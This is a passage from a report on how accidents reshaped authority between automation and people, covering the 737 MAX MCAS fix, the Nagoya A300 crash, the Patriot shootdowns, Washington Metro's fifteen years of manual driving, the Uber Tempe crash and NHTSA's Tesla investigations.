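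| Crews could not identify and manage the failure | Boeing revised or added eight procedures, and pilots must train in a simulator |
| The sensor disagreement alert did not work on every aircraft | It is now standard |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | Each flight control computer checks the other's commands and can block them |
| A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor | Repairers make an extra independent check, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before it returned to service |

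The first change would probably have prevented both crashes. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and 59 on the Ethiopian one, far above the new threshold of 5.5 degrees, so MCAS would have switched itself off for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose that threshold to allow for normal differences between sensors on opposite sides of the nose. For smaller differences, the software uses the middle value of the two current readings and its own previous result, so one erratic sensor has little effect.

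The second and third changes protect the aircraft if the first fails. A pilot can still pause MCAS with the trim switches, but when the pilot releases them, MCAS can complete only what remains of the original movement.

The FAA also changed what it expected of pilots, requiring that after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This is better than replacing the four-second figure with a more realistic one, because some pilot would eventually take longer than that too.

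The six questions from the start of this report show what the redesign changed.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who senses? | One angle-of-attack sensor | Two, which the software compares |
| Who decides? | Software, repeatedly, for as long as the reading stays high | Software, once for each time the angle rises |
| Who acts? | The stabiliser motor, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time with no overall limit | The same motor, by up to 2.5 degrees in total for each event |
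| Who can overrule? | Pilots, with the trim or cutout switches | The same, and the column alone is enough to keep the aircraft level |
| How much time do they have? | Boeing assumed an immediate response, and a full activation took about 9 seconds | Safety does not depend on a fast procedure |
| Who answers afterwards? | The pilot in command answers for the flight, and Boeing employees made some certification findings for the FAA | The pilot still answers for the flight, but the FAA made every finding on the new MCAS itself |

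### Objections to the remedy

Some critics asked why the 737 MAX should have MCAS at all. The FAA replied that the aircraft would not meet the rules on column feel without it, and that Boeing had not offered a comparable replacement. Boeing had earlier tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

The new software switches MCAS off when the sensors disagree, and the aircraft flies on without it. The FAA's tests found that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without MCAS, which supports critics who argue that an aircraft safe to fly without the system may not need it. But without MCAS the column would feel too light in unusual manoeuvres, and this is easier to justify for the rest of one flight after a rare failure than on every flight.

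Some engineers wanted more than two sensors, because software that compares two readings can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which reading is right. If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS keeps working with the other and again relies on a single source. The FAA considers a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and says it would cause at most one MCAS activation. The European regulator, EASA, let the aircraft fly again in January 2021 but pressed Boeing to add a third source, calculated from other instruments.

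A further concern was that the hand wheel pilots use to trim after cutting the motor's power can become very hard to turn at high speed. Boeing measured the forces in flight tests and tested pilots' strength on a mock-up, and the FAA accepted that the wheel met the requirements. The revised checklist tells crews that slowing down makes the wheel easier to turn. Pilots should need the wheel less because MCAS can no longer push the stabiliser so far.

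The objection about alerts has the most support. A faulty sensor can still set off a false stall warning and conflicting speed readings at the same time. FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), an independent panel's review of the redesign, found the aircraft safe to return to service but listed eight longer-term actions, four of which were still open that November. One was for Boeing to give the airspeed disagreement alert a suitable priority, so that busy pilots would know what to deal with first. The panel did not make this a condition of return, partly because the issues also applied to the 737 NG, which had flown more than 190 million hours without MCAS. That record is good evidence that crews can usually handle such alerts when no software is pushing the nose down, though it doesn't show that the alerts are well designed.

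### Changing certification

The NTSB wanted changes well beyond one aircraft. In September 2019, as the NTSB told the Senate, it made seven recommendations, all to the FAA. It asked the FAA to:

- make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that might accompany a failure
- require the same for all other airliners certified in the United States, and notify foreign regulators
- develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, then write them into the rules
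- set standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, then require such systems in airliners.

A joint study by the FAA and industry had already warned in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory. The NTSB compared the two crashes with Air France 447, in which a burst of messages had not helped the crew find the underlying fault.

Congress took up several of these points in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act requires safety assessments to consider "realistic pilot response times". Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and how that system can fail. The Act also gives the FAA more say over which of a manufacturer's employees may do certification work on the agency's behalf, and limits what the agency may delegate.

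The FAA responded most fully on the 737 MAX itself. Before the aircraft returned to service, the agency evaluated the new design in a simulator with crews from several airlines and reviewed how the alerts worked together. Wider reforms took longer. In April 2024 the FAA issued a rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems, and that August it revised its rules on safety assessments. The NTSB had wanted the assumptions behind airliners already in service to be re-examined, but such certification rules mostly govern new applications and do not reopen those assumptions.

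Congress also weakened one of its own requirements. The Act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 without a modern crew alerting system, which the 737 MAX lacks. Two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, missed the deadline, and Congress exempted them that month. In return, Boeing had to add the third source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning, and eventually fit both to earlier MAX aircraft. Boeing had argued that pilots who switch between versions are safer if the cockpits are the same. This is a real safety consideration, but Boeing had also left MCAS out of the manual because it wanted to keep cockpits alike.

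### Nagoya

In an earlier crash, pilots and automation had also pushed in opposite directions. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, when the first officer accidentally selected go-around mode, which makes an aircraft abandon a landing and climb. The crew tried to continue the landing and then engaged the autopilot. The first officer pushed the column forward to descend while the autopilot moved the stabiliser nose-up to climb.

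For a while the two inputs roughly cancelled out, which hid how far the stabiliser had moved. When the engines went to high thrust, the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The pilots could have disconnected the autopilot at any time by pressing a button, but pushing the column did not disconnect it in this mode, although a strong push would have on some other aircraft.

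Strong evidence shows that a remedy existed before the Nagoya crash. Japan's accident investigation commission reported in 1996 that Airbus had issued a service bulletin in June 1993, ten months before the crash. The bulletin offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet if a pilot pushed the controls with about 15 kilograms of force. Three similar incidents had occurred between 1985 and 1991. Airbus recommended the modification, but no regulator required it, and China Airlines planned to install it when the flight computers next needed repair. The struggle with the autopilot at Nagoya began at about 1,000 feet, so the modification would probably have disconnected it in time. Regulators made the modification mandatory after the crash.

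This change took very little authority from the autopilot, which could still fly a go-around. It let pilots override the autopilot by doing what they would naturally do in a struggle with it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Armies face a harder version of this choice, because an air defence system that waits for a person may act too late. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile homing in on its radar and shot it down on the night of 22–23 March, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

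The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had the authority to refuse the launch, but little independent information to base a refusal on. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the Patriot's software classified the aircraft as a missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

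In the second case, described in Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the computer was in automatic mode but the launchers were on standby and could not fire. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, and the system then fired without a further command. Keeping the launchers on standby had informally limited the machine's authority, and the order removed that limit, apparently without anyone intending to permit it to fire.

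A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had operated largely automatically. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this. Automatic operation suited the heavy missile attacks that designers had expected, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. A system that mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would therefore produce about as many false targets as real ones.

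Restricting automatic fire does more to prevent accidents like the second shootdown than accidents like the first. A rule that a person must approve every launch would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because a person did approve that launch. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot for the US Army, argued that an operator's approval protects people only if the operator has the training and information to question the machine. The task force also called for better identification of friendly aircraft and better links between batteries and other sensors, changes that would have given the Tornado's crew a better chance of surviving.

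### Narrowing authority or removing it

Regulators and operators can limit a machine's authority, as the FAA did with MCAS, or remove it, as the Washington Metro did when it stopped running trains automatically after a fatal collision in 2009.

Taking authority away from a machine is quick and doesn't require knowing what went wrong, so it is a sensible precaution while investigators are still looking for the fault. The second 737 MAX crash, less than five months after Lion Air's, was possible only because the planes were still flying with the old software. But removing authority also hands the machine's work to people, who may be out of practice or too slow, and gives up whatever the machine did well. Removing the autopilot from an A300, for example, would not have made most flights safer.

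Narrowing a machine's authority keeps those benefits, but engineers have to understand the failure well enough to choose the right limit. AECL did not understand the failure well enough when it redesigned the Therac-25's turntable switch after the Hamilton overdose. Narrowing also takes longer. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the 737 MAX. The new limits also required extra software, which could have its own faults. During flight tests, a warning light came on because the two flight computers were working from slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software again.

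Whether a machine loses authority after an accident depends mainly on whether a person can do the job in the time available. Pilots can fly a 737 MAX without MCAS, so the software can switch itself off whenever its sensors disagree. A Patriot crew under attack by ballistic missiles may have only seconds to respond, so an army that protects its own aircraft by forbidding automatic fire accepts a greater risk that a missile will get through. That risk is easier to accept when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber missiles, as in Iraq, than in a war with heavy missile attacks.

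## Can a change of control outlast the reason for it?

The Washington Metro stopped running its trains automatically in June 2009, which managers called a precaution while investigators looked for the fault. Thirteen months later, the investigators reported that the fault was in a different part of the system from the one Metro had switched off. Even so, operators went on driving by hand for more than fifteen years.

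### The collision near Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Red Line train hit the back of another that had stopped on a curve near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, which was in automatic mode. The operator of the stopped train had been driving by hand, against Metro's rules, because he did not trust the automation to stop at the right place along the platform.

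The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes three parts of Metro's train control. Automatic train protection detects trains and sends each one a maximum speed, which drops to zero if the track ahead is occupied. Automatic train supervision manages routes and timetables. Automatic train operation accelerates, brakes and stops the train at platforms, but never exceeds the speed that the protection system allows. When a person drives, the protection system still sends those speeds and brakes the train if the operator ignores them.

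At Fort Totten, the protection failed. Metro's track is divided into blocks, each with its own circuit. A transmitter sends a signal along the rails to a receiver, and if the signal arrives, the equipment treats the block as empty. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the block shows as occupied. In one 738-foot block, ageing electronics produced a stray signal that reached the receiver without passing through the rails, so the block showed as empty even with a train on it.

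The fault became dangerous five days before the crash, when a crew replaced a part and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent. From then on the circuit missed almost every train. An undetected train receives no speed command and slows down, but most trains had enough momentum to coast into the next block, which detected them. On 22 June one train entered at only about 25 mph, because of congestion ahead, and stopped with its whole length inside the faulty block. The train behind it had also stopped, and about 17 seconds later the protection system cleared that second train to travel at 55 mph.

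An operator driving by hand would have received the same clearance. The whole rear of the stopped train came into view only 470 feet away. The NTSB calculated that if the emergency brakes had been applied at that instant, the trains would still have collided at about 24 mph, and that with a three-second delay they would have collided at about 44 mph. The operator pressed the emergency brake. Someone driving by hand and expecting a train ahead might have gone more slowly, which could have made the crash less severe or prevented it. Manual driving would not have corrected the false clearance, however.

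Metro had missed an earlier chance to find such faults. In June 2005 a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect stopped trains. Two operators whose trains were in automatic mode each saw a train ahead and braked, stopping by their own estimates 50 and 20 feet short. Metro's engineers then introduced a test that simulated a train in the middle of a block, which would have exposed the Fort Totten fault. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about the test. Controllers had little chance of noticing the fault because their system generated about 8,000 track circuit alarms a week and cleared them automatically. The NTSB included the circuit failure and Metro's failure to adopt the test throughout the system in its probable cause, but not automatic driving.

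### Why manual driving lasted

In June 2009 Metro's general manager said manual driving was necessary until the investigation and Metro's own review produced more information, according to the trade journal METRO Magazine. The NTSB's report supplied much of that information in July 2010. The NTSB recommended that Metro remove every circuit module of the faulty generation, test the others regularly and analyse all the ways the system could fail to detect a train. None of its 15 new recommendations to Metro's management was for manual driving.

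By 2011 Metro was giving a more specific reason. Its deputy general manager said operators would drive for several more years because "well over half" of the suspect modules still needed replacing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Metro* (2011).

Trains driven by hand relied on the same modules to keep them apart, which weakens this reason for keeping the automation off. Unsafe modules would have endangered manual trains too, and if the modules were safe, the crash no longer gave Metro a reason to avoid automatic operation. The best defence of the policy is that a person at the controls may notice a fault that the protection system misses. The Rosslyn operators noticed such a fault in automatic mode, although Bainbridge's account of monitoring suggests that someone actively driving is more likely to be watching the track.

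Metro had other problems with automation, some from before the crash. Operators had been opening the doors by hand since April 2008, after doors opened on the wrong side, according to an article on the website of the rail union BLET. The article also describes an incident in which the automated system sent a train a command to travel at 45 mph where the limit was 15.

In September 2014 Metro announced that computers would soon drive about six Red Line trains a day outside peak hours (METRO Magazine, *D.C. Metro bringing back computer-driven trains 5 years after fatal crash*, 2014). But ten years after the 2009 crash, Metro was in no rush to return to automation (Tuss, *No Timetable to Return to Automated Operation 10 Years After Metro Crash*).

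When Metro did prepare to return to automatic operation, its own procedures hindered it. *Audit ATC 2021* (2021), by the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which oversees the railway, found that Metro was working towards the return without following its own safety certification process. Another WMSC audit (2024) found that some maintenance staff did not understand how to maintain the AF-800W, a type of circuit module that Metro had begun installing before the crash to replace the old ones. Metro was also failing to act on data about the health of the train control system. These were good reasons for concern, but again they mostly involved equipment that manual trains needed just as much.

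### The return

The commission approved automatic driving on the Red Line on 9 December 2024, and it began on 15 December. Metro planned to add the Green Line on 13 April 2025, but the commission refused because trains were stopping in the wrong place at stations.

WMSC's *Red Signal Overruns* (2025) lists what Metro had to do before it could extend automation to the Green and Yellow lines:

- set up a formal process for reviewing station overruns, in which a train stops beyond its marker on the platform
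- produce a schedule for updating the software and adjusting the antennas on its newest cars, the 7000 series
- add protection for people working on the track within 800 feet of the marker
- report every month on whether operators, controllers and track workers were following the rules
- set out how and when it would disable a button that lets operators cancel a station stop
- make operators contact controllers again as a safeguard for track workers, or find another safeguard.

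Metro objected that protecting track workers had nothing to do with who was driving. The commission approved automatic operation on the two lines on 20 May, and it began three days later. WMSC's *Red Blue Green and Yellow Line ATO Inspection* (2025) records that for a few weeks, Yellow Line trains ran automatically between Pentagon and King Street while operators had to drive Blue Line trains by hand on the same track. The Blue, Orange and Silver lines followed on 15 June.

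An operator still sits in every cab to watch the track and handle the doors and announcements. Operators also take over in bad weather, when people are working on the track, when trains in both directions share one track, and when a train passes through a junction with a failed signal. Automation does not cover rail yards or maintenance vehicles. So people still drive in many of the situations where something has already gone wrong, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

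Metro brought back automation and higher speeds together. Automatic trains can run at up to 75 mph and trains driven by hand at up to 59 mph, according to WTOP's *What do riders think of the newly automated trains* (2024). Metro reported that an end-to-end Red Line trip fell from 70 to 66 minutes, but some of that gain may come from the higher speed limit rather than automation.

### What a few clean months prove

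Metro's main safety argument was that automation prevents red signal overruns, in which a train passes a stop signal without permission. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), a paper for the transit authority's board, reported no such overruns on the Red Line between 15 December 2024 and early April 2025, compared with three on the lines where people still drove the trains.

The commission counted 42 red signal overruns over a longer period, from January 2021 to April 2025. Of these, 23 involved maintenance vehicles or happened in rail yards, and another 13 happened on the main line in conditions where automation could not have prevented them. Automation could have prevented the other six.

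Six overruns in 52 months is a low rate, so a few months without one prove little. Across the whole system, the number to expect in four months without any automation is:

6 ÷ 52 × 4 ≈ 0.46

If such overruns happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in four months is:

e^(−0.46) ≈ 0.63

Even if automation had no effect, there was therefore about a two in three chance of a clean record. The chance is higher for the Red Line alone, because it would have had only some of the six. If it had a third of them, for example, the chance of four clean months rises to about 86 per cent.

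The comparison with the manual lines is no more conclusive. Metro's figures imply that automatic Red Line trains made about 16 per cent of all station stops. If the three overruns had been equally likely at any stop in the system, the chance that all three would fall outside that 16 per cent is 0.84³, or about 59 per cent. The whole system would have to run for about 26 months without an overrun before the probability of such a run occurring by chance fell below 5 per cent.

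Automation may still help, since the commission accepted that it could have prevented six overruns. That is better evidence than the months without an overrun of that kind. But the likely benefit is only about 1.4 fewer overruns a year, and the total can rise even if automation works perfectly. Metro had nine red signal overruns of all kinds in 2023, 14 in 2024 and six in the first four months of 2025, which is a rate of 18 a year.

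In June 2025 Metro said that no train in automatic operation had passed a red signal since December, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025). This count excludes times when operators take over, which is when most of the earlier main line overruns happened.

Automation also depends on the protection system to recognise a red signal. In June 2024 technicians set up a test incorrectly, and the protection system cleared a train near King Street to travel at 55 mph when the signal was red. The operator went past the signal. An automatic train would probably have done the same, but the operator at least had a chance to notice the signal.

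### More trains missed their marks

Station overruns rose sharply on the Red Line after the change. The figures below come from WMATA's board paper.

| Period | Manual trains, whole system | Automatic trains, Red Line |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 24 | 84 |
| 16 January to 15 February | 24 | 69 |
| 16 February to 15 March | 25 | 46 |
| 16 March to 5 April | 17 | 13 |

Metro pointed out that automatic trains had stopped correctly 99.97 per cent of the time, which means they overran about once in every 3,200 stops. Metro trains make about 1.15 million stops a month in total, which implies that manual trains overran roughly once in every 40,000 stops. Automatic trains were therefore about twelve times as likely to overrun, although the gap narrowed over the period.

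Both the equipment and the operators contributed to the overruns. At Judiciary Square station, some 7000-series cars detected position markers that were not there. Operators also caused overruns by pressing the button that cancels a station stop. In March, Metro began disabling that button, which took an override away from operators.

The Red Line had recorded 273 overruns by 10 June, and engineers still could not fully explain them, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025). The Green and Yellow lines started better, with 25 overruns in their first ten days compared with 40 on the Red Line, according to WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive*. A commission engineer credited lessons from the Red Line but called the equipment "very much antiquated technology".

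Metro and the commission disagreed about how much the station overruns mattered. Metro argued that they have no connection with the system that keeps trains apart, and that similar railways do not count them as safety events. In April the commission said the automation "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations", which was its purpose. The commission was also concerned about people working on the track near stations. A train that overruns its platform marker is usually less dangerous than one that passes a red signal and may meet another train, so the two counts should not simply be added together. But Metro had argued for automation on the grounds that it would prevent one or two serious errors a year, and the Red Line had 84 smaller ones in its first month of automation.

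### When should a precaution end?

Metro's decision in June 2009 to switch to manual driving was reasonable, even though automatic driving turned out not to be at fault. Nobody yet knew what had failed, and operators could take over at once because they already drove by hand in the early mornings and around maintenance work. Tests between October and December also showed that the danger extended beyond one block. Of the 1,482 circuits tested, 82 had the same kind of stray signal, and in eight it was strong enough to need correcting.

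The case for manual driving weakened as Metro learned more and the drawbacks accumulated. If the rate of preventable red signal overruns since 2021 had held throughout, manual driving would have allowed about 21 of them in fifteen and a half years. The commission's summaries mention no injuries from the six red signal overruns it described in detail in 2025, but each such error creates a risk of collision. Metro also estimated that automatic driving at full speed on every line would save about $7 million in a year.

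If Metro's managers had set a review of manual driving for July 2011, a year after the NTSB's report, they would have had to justify the policy again by explaining what it protected passengers from and what would allow it to end. They could have pointed to the modules, but then they would have had to explain why those modules were safe enough for manual trains. A review might have separated the urgent question of whether the track circuits worked, which affected every train, from the question of who should drive.

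Regular reviews would not necessarily have brought automation back much sooner, because the doors and the old station-stopping equipment needed work and the 2021 audit showed that Metro was still not following its own certification process. But reviews could have made Metro record comparable overrun figures before the change and run a small trial like the one it announced in 2014. Managers would then have had better evidence in 2025 than four clean months.

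The Greater Washington Board of Trade, a business group that wanted automation back, complained of a "years-long delay" in approval. Its *Letter to WMATA and WMSC Boards Urging Dispute Resolution Process* proposed a different remedy, a formal way to settle disputes between Metro and the commission. Yet the commission approved the Red Line 38 days after Metro's formal notice and the Green Line after 67. A dispute process could have shortened those waits, but most of the fifteen years passed before Metro asked for approval.

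## How have crashes changed the roles of driver, car and company?

The Washington Metro took fifteen years to let its trains drive themselves again. Roles can change much faster on the road, because a company can send new software to every car it runs or has sold. Since 2018, crashes have led companies and regulators to give some tasks to the car and others to people.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

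On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber was using the car to test its own driving software, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The table shows the last seconds before the crash, using data from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

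| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
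| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

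Uber had limited what the software could do in an emergency because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. Ford had a similar concern about BlueCruise. Uber's software waited one second before braking hard, which gave it time to check the danger and gave the operator time to take over, but the operator heard no alert when the pause began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash after the pause, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

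Another setting limited how quickly the braking could build up. The software could slow the car by up to 7 metres per second every second (7 m/s²), but it could increase that braking by only 5 m/s² each second. Reaching full braking therefore took:

7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds

Even without the pause, the car would have hit the woman before it was braking fully.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it may overstate the system's performance.

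The operator was therefore the main protection in an emergency. She had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to supervise the driving and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, her account was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

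She still had time to stop. When the radar first detected the woman, she was about 107 metres away and in clear view. The car was travelling at 19.8 metres per second, and police estimated that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. For a driver who took two seconds to react:

stopping distance = (19.8 × 2) + 19.8² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 61 metres

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It said that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency contributed to the crash. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use, but investigators found no evidence that it had ever checked video of this operator before the crash.

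Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But nobody was prosecuted for the decisions to remove the second operator and switch off the Volvo's braking.

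Before Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it reversed both decisions by putting two people in each car again and working with Volvo to keep the factory braking on. It also removed the one-second pause, let full braking build up in 0.35 seconds, and made the software store an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

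These changes gave the machine more control over braking and left each operator with less to do. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the same settings might have caused more false alarms at 45 mph. Uber sold the self-driving unit two years later.

The NTSB also wanted companies that tested such systems on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment to NHTSA. These assessments were voluntary at the time. NHTSA (2020) repeated the recommendation in its reply.

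### What Tesla's recall changed

Tesla's customers supervise their own cars in a similar way to Uber's operators, who were trained employees, but usually with no training. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

That total overstates Autopilot's role. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), another vehicle was at fault in 165 of the crashes, 81 were unrelated or happened without Autopilot fully engaged, and 131 were impossible to classify. The most serious group was 211 crashes, with 14 deaths, in which a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.

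For 109 of these frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds. Most drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet they had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, so a driver could meet those requirements without paying enough attention to prevent a crash.

In a further 111 crashes, the driver had apparently turned the wheel enough to cancel the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted small steering corrections and then switched its steering off. Other manufacturers' systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed. Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, although it relied on them to step in.

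NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate because Tesla received data mainly from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar equipment. Only 18 per cent of crashes reported to US police involve airbags. The review is good evidence that drivers were not paying attention, but it does not show whether Autopilot was more or less dangerous than driving by hand.

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023 to update their software. It acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall notice, quoted by the news site Teslarati, said the update would include more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers used the steering feature away from highways, and suspension for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The driver kept full responsibility, but the car gained more power to withhold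 the steering feature from inattentive drivers. The Florida crash behind *Benavides v. Tesla* had happened more than four years before the update.

By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a dealer visit reach so many vehicles. But this figure does not show whether the remedy worked.

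NHTSA had doubts about the remedy within months. In April 2024 it closed the original investigation and opened another into whether the remedy worked, described in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problem, and NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had left them out of the recall.

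Twenty crashes among two million cars cannot show whether the update reduced the crash rate. A test gives more direct evidence. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The test covers only one condition, but an important one, because a driver who wants to avoid monitoring can cover the camera.

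### When the driver gets too little warning

Tesla's Full Self-Driving does more than Autopilot. It changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, but the driver must still supervise it. In two investigations, NHTSA is examining whether the system gives an attentive driver enough time to do so.

The first concerns poor visibility. Full Self-Driving relies entirely on cameras, and software is supposed to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust makes them unreliable. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software gave no warning or only one immediately before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This resembles the invented tank accident, because the warning depends on the sensors that are failing.

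Tesla began work on a better warning system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla said in April 2025 that it had eliminated the problem with glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also suspects that Tesla reported too few crashes because of gaps in its data.

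The second investigation concerns cars that break traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars went through red lights and others moved into oncoming lanes. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped at the light, then driven into the junction while it was still red. A driver who sees the car stop has good reason to think it has detected the red light, and may have little time to react when it sets off.

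Most of the Autopilot crashes involved drivers who had time to react but were not paying attention. When the car suddenly makes a wrong move, even an attentive driver may have too little time to react, and stricter monitoring would not help. The software would have to make fewer such moves or announce them earlier.

By December 2025 the number of reported traffic violations had risen to at least 80, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla's FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*. Most were reported in owners' complaints, which NHTSA has to check. Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, and NHTSA (2026) extended the company's deadline.

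Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* lists three federal investigations of Full Self-Driving in March 2026, including one into Tesla's crash reporting. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports a petition about Tesla's Robotaxi service. The table gives the most recent step in each case.

| Subject | Vehicles | Most recent step |
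|---|---|---|
| Whether the Autopilot remedy worked | 2.03 million | NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024, and Tesla reported 98.8 per cent of cars updated in January 2026 |
| Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | 3.2 million | NHTSA began an engineering analysis in March 2026 and is examining six more incidents |
| Full Self-Driving and traffic violations | 2.88 million | Preliminary evaluation, with Tesla's answers due by 23 February 2026 |
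| Tesla's crash reporting | – | Under investigation in March 2026 |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | NHTSA was reviewing the petition in October 2026 |
| The Katy crash | 1 | NHTSA and the NTSB were both investigating in July 2026 |

NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). The analysis does not mean that a recall will follow.

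### Ford's cameras and China's rules

NHTSA faulted Autopilot for weak driver monitoring. Tracking the driver's gaze with a camera is not enough by itself, since BlueCruise does this and still rated the San Antonio driver attentive just before he crashed. How well such monitoring works depends on how long a driver must look at the road before the software counts them as attentive.

NHTSA upgraded its own BlueCruise investigation to an engineering analysis in January 2025. The investigation covers about 129,000 Mach-Es already on the road, which the NTSB's recommendations to Ford left out. NHTSA can press for a recall of these cars, so its investigation could do more for their drivers than the NTSB's report.

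China introduced rules for the whole industry in response to a crash on 29 March 2025, when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three students. According to Xiaomi, the car had been driving itself at 116 km/h under the driver's supervision when it warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier within a few seconds at about 97 km/h.

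The following month, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise such systems as "autonomous" or "smart" driving. It also told them not to use software updates to test driver assistance on customers without approval. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard, due to take effect in 2027, that would require cars to check drivers' hands and eyes.

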